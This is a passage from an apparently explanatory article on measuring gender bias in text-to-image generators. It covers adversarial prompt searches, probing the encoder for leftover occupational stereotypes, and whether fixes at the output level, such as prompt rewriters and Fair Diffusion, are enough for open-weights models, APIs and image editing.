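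Small details in a description seem to have a large effect on the gender of the figures. Two of the team's examples describe a medical professional in a lab coat in a modern hospital. When the description included a stethoscope, 67% of the figures were men, and when it included a clipboard, 70% were women. Each percentage is based on only about ten images, so the difference would need to be confirmed with a larger sample.

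Even so, the fine-tuned model drew fewer men than the original under every kind of prompt written or found to favour men. Extra training on the prompts from the search can also improve the model. After this training, a search at λ = 100 reached 47% men, compared with 71% after the same amount of extra training on ordinary occupation prompts. The team reports this only for searches towards men, so the extra training might have made it easier to find prompts that favour women.

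The search needs access to activity inside the generator, but an auditor can get most of its benefit without that access by asking a language model for neutral-sounding prompts that favour one group. On two newer generators that nobody had debiased, these prompts produced a higher share of men than the search did: 81% against 68% at best on FLUX, and 79% against 71% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The team had to run a cut-down search on those two, with one patch of noise instead of ten.

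### Probing the model's internal representations

The third test applies the method of Gonen and Goldberg to a generator. Before the remedy, the auditor notes which gender the generator mostly draws for each of several hundred occupations. After the remedy, the auditor records the encoder's numbers for the same neutral prompts, trains a simple classifier on some of the occupations, and has it guess the old lean of the rest. If half of the occupations leaned each way, a convenient summary is

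signal kept = (accuracy after − 50%) / (accuracy before − 50%)

For the word embeddings, this gives 81% for the first remedy and 96% for the second.

*LightFair* is an obvious candidate for this test because its training goal closely resembles the first of those remedies. Making "CEO" equally distant from male and female pictures doesn't guarantee that "CEO" has moved away from the other jobs that used to return men. Fair Diffusion leaves the encoder untouched, so the classifier would do exactly as well as before.

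A high score does not prove harm. Mechanics and nurses do different work, and a classifier could recover the old stereotypes from accurate information the encoder holds about engines and patients. The auditor therefore has to change the numbers the classifier relied on and see whether the images change too. Shi and colleagues did something similar with a face generator that takes no prompt. By rescaling the features they had identified, they raised the share of men from roughly 30% to 70%. This shows that the features control the figure's gender, but not that a word like "nurse" activates them. Some features also represented more than gender. One, a side-on pose, was linked to age as well, so rescaling it could also change how people are shown.

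Bias inside the model may never appear in its images, so the probe is best used to decide what to test next. If the probe shows that nurses and receptionists still cluster together in the model, the auditor can write more prompts about both.

### Do only the images matter?

An operator could reasonably argue that bias left in the model's weights harms nobody if every request returns a fair mix of images. Viewers see only the images, and the survey experiments by AlDahoul and colleagues found effects from the faces people saw. Leaving the model alone also lets the operator change the target mix without retraining. Friedrich and colleagues make a related case for Fair Diffusion, which gives users some control that only organisations with large computing resources had before.

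The argument works for a closed product where every request passes through the fix and the operator tests the kinds of prompts customers send. It is weaker in four common situations.

Anyone who downloads an open-weights model gets it without the operator's prompt rewriter or output filter. These users see the model's untreated output, so judging bias by what users see is a reason to correct the bias in the weights.

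An API may skip the prompt rewriting that a chat product applies, so the argument holds only if the operator applies the remedy to every way of accessing the model, or at least tells developers which ones lack it.

**Image editing.** When a user uploads a photograph of a woman and asks for a portrait of her as a chief executive, the photograph already determines the gender, so a prompt rewriter can't vary it, and there is no batch of images to apply a quota to. The generator could still make her look older or more masculine because it associates those traits with the job. The tests described above all start from text, so how often this happens is an open question. An auditor could test for it by having the generator edit the same set of portraits into several occupations and comparing the results.

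How much unusual prompts matter depends on how often people write them. If 90% of requests return 50% men and the other 10% return 76%, the overall share is 52.6%, which few users would notice. But a publisher whose house style calls for long, detailed descriptions might get 76% every time. A rewriter that names a gender could work better than fine-tuning on such prompts, because an explicit word is a strong instruction, but Plitsis and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison. An operator can measure the effect in its own product by drawing test prompts from its logs and reporting results for the long ones separately.
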